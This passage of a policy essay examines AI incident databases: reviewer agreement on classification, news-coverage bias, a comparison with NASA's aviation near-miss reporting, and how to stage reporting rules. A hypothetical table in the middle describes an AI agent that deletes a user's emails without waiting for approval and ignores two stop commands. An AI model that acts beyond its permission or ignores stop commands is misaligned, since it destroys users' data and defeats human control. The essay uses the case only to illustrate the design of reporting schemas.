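| MIT | 10 | Severity of harm / EU risk level | 0.31 / 0.56 |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | 5 | Security labels | 0.71 (overlap) |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | 31 | Cause of the fault | 0.89 |

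The engineers' high score could be due to their inside information or to having only four categories. MIT's figures are rough because its sample is so small. In Popchanovska and colleagues' study, the two reviewers chose identical labels for only 27% of records despite a kappa of 0.76. Each record could have up to five labels, and reviewers who agreed on four but not the fifth did not count as an exact match.

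Disagreement between reviewers matters most when staff change. Suppose one reviewer calls 30% of reports serious and a successor with a lower threshold calls 45% of similar reports serious. The annual figures will show a 50% rise in serious incidents, although only the reviewer has changed. An agency can detect this by asking both reviewers to classify the same sample of reports.

AI may reduce the problem. Popchanovska and colleagues' model agreed with each reviewer more closely (0.84 and 0.88) than the reviewers agreed with each other. In MIT's pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level of agreement after researchers improved its instructions, though they tested the improvements on the same ten incidents. MIT now plans to reclassify the whole AIID.

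But AI can be consistently wrong. Popchanovska and colleagues also used a model to extract companies' actions from news articles, and a second model rated 87% of a sample of 375 extracted statements as faithful to the source. In most of the errors, the first model left out a qualification or the name of whoever made the claim, so an allegation could enter the data as fact.

### What the news leaves out

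Databases built from news reflect journalists' choices about what to cover. A lawsuit over a chatbot makes a good story, but a fault that a company quietly repairs may never be reported. For this reason, Popchanovska and colleagues warn that their figures probably exaggerate the share of legal and financial responses. Combining databases does not help much if they all rely on news, and 1,143 of Jiao and colleagues' 1,331 incidents came from the OECD's news-based monitor.

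The editors' choices also affect the totals. The AIID added 108 incident numbers in the three months to January 2026, according to an earlier roundup by Atherton, and 148 in the three months to July, a rise of 37%. At least 15 of the 148 concerned Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people, because Atherton had noticed AI-generated election videos there and searched older local coverage. Without those 15, the rise would have been 23%. Atherton warned readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

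Journalists still use the database to describe trends. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The AIID does contain more reports, but the figure cannot show whether AI became more dangerous. If the number of people using AI had doubled each year, a 50% annual rise in incidents would mean the rate per user had fallen by a quarter each year. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the totals for past years also change as editors add old cases.

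### How pilots came to report their mistakes

American aviation once had a similar shortage of near-miss reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

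The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe events in their own words. Experienced aviation staff read the reports and may phone for more details. They then remove information that could identify the reporter and add a selection of the reports to a public database. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the people who can correct it.

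People who report incidents also get limited immunity. The FAA generally will not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days and have had no violation in the previous five years. It can still record the violation, and the immunity does not cover accidents or crimes.

AI has no equivalent of this combination. The AIID is independent, but it cannot protect anyone from punishment. In California, the attorney general can receive incident reports and also enforces the law against developers. A promise like the FAA's would also work less well for AI. The FAA controls the penalty that pilots fear most, while an AI company fears lawsuits and losing customers as well as fines, and its employees may fear the company. A regulator cannot remove those other risks by promising not to fine the company, so legislators would have to limit the use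 of reports in court and protect employees who submit them.

Pilots are also trained observers who share a vocabulary, while most chatbot users do not know which version of a model they are using. A report about a confusing runway can be useful for decades, but a fault in one AI model may disappear with the next release. AI does have one advantage, because a saved log can show exactly what a user typed and what an agent did, whereas a pilot has to rely partly on memory.

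*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats anonymity, enforcement and the response to a report as separate design choices. A government could therefore adopt aviation's confidential narrative reports without its immunity rules. But even a well-designed voluntary system cannot measure how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people chose not to report it.

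### One agent failure in two databases

Suppose two agencies receive a report about an agent that deletes emails. The first uses a narrow schema, while the second asks for a few core facts and keeps the user's full account.

| Field | Narrow schema | Short core and full narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | February 2026 |
| System | AI assistant | Names and versions of the agent and its model |
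| Harm | Loss of data | Loss of data |
| Cause | Malfunction | Not yet known |
| Account | Not kept | The agent was supposed to suggest emails to delete and wait for approval, but it started deleting them. It ignored two stop commands, so the user shut down the computer. |
| Evidence | Not kept | A log showing that the agent had shortened its record of the conversation and lost the instruction to wait |

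In 2028 both agencies replace "malfunction" with three new categories: acting without permission, ignoring a stop command and losing an earlier instruction. The first agency cannot tell which applies to the old report. The second can assign all three, although it needs the log to assign the last one.

Suppose each agency received 1,000 malfunction reports in 2026, and in 40 of them an agent ignored a stop command. In 2028 the true number of such reports is 60, a rise of 50%, but the first agency's chart shows a jump from zero to 60.

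The second agency can reread its 1,000 old reports. At ten minutes each, this takes about 170 hours, or roughly a month for one person. But nobody asked about stop commands in 2026, so perhaps only 30 of the 40 users mentioned them. Comparing 30 with 60 would suggest that the problem had doubled. For a fair comparison, the agency should also count the 2028 cases from the users' accounts alone, ignoring answers to the new question. If three-quarters of users still mention the stop command without being asked, it will find 45 cases, and the rise from 30 to 45 is the correct 50%.

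Keeping full accounts also has drawbacks. An email user's report may contain other people's private messages, and a company's log may reveal trade secrets. The agency would have to restrict access to the originals and publish edited versions, which would take staff time and make the agency's work harder for outsiders to check.

### Should governments build databases first?

Agencies have good reasons to build incident databases before other kinds of oversight. An agency can still write a test or register a data centre next year, but it cannot record this year's incidents once the evidence has gone. A database is also inexpensive to start, and waiting has little benefit because staff learn which categories they need mainly by reading reports.

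The argument is weaker for events already reported in the news. Atherton could recover old stories from Kosovo, and in mid-2026 the AIID added a wrongful arrest from 2021. Another public database of news stories could start later and still recover much of what it had missed.

The evidence most at risk is what journalists never see, such as near misses, system logs and the exact version of a model that its developer later withdraws. Paeth and colleagues warn that some of this will be missing even if reporting is compulsory, because a system may not have recorded enough or somebody may have destroyed the logs. A government should therefore start by requiring companies to preserve such evidence. For example, companies could keep the logs of serious failures for a few years and hand them over if the agency asked. This would be useful even before anyone had agreed on how to classify the failures.

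Reporting takes more work than preservation. If companies file 2,000 reports a year and each takes eight hours, they spend 16,000 hours on reporting, or about ten full-time jobs. If there are 50 near misses for every reportable incident, requiring the same form for all of them would add the work of about 500 full-time jobs, and the agency would need many more people to read the reports. A short voluntary form for near misses would take much less work, but companies would report fewer of them.

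Companies may also write less if they expect their reports to be used in lawsuits. A company that avoids the word "error" on a lawyer's advice can meet the legal deadline and still tell the regulator very little. Confidentiality encourages candour but prevents victims and independent researchers from using the reports. Publishing regular summaries and urgent warnings while withholding identities is a reasonable compromise. It will not help someone who needs the original report to prove a claim, so companies should still have to disclose the underlying evidence in court.

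Early categories can also be hard to change, especially once they are in a statute. Only legislators can extend California's definition of a critical safety incident to cover an agent that ignores a stop command without injuring anyone. As with compute thresholds, the law could set the basic duty and a few core fields, and leave the details to the agency. Whenever the agency changed a category, it could classify 200 reports under both versions, which would take about 33 extra hours at ten minutes a report.

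*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Governments can introduce these in stages. They could start now with voluntary reports that include a full narrative of the incident, collected by a body that cannot punish the people who submit them. Companies could begin preserving logs at the same time. Mandatory reporting should start with deaths, serious injuries and major disruption, where the need for information is strong enough to justify the burden. The voluntary reports would then help officials decide which near misses to add to the mandatory scheme.
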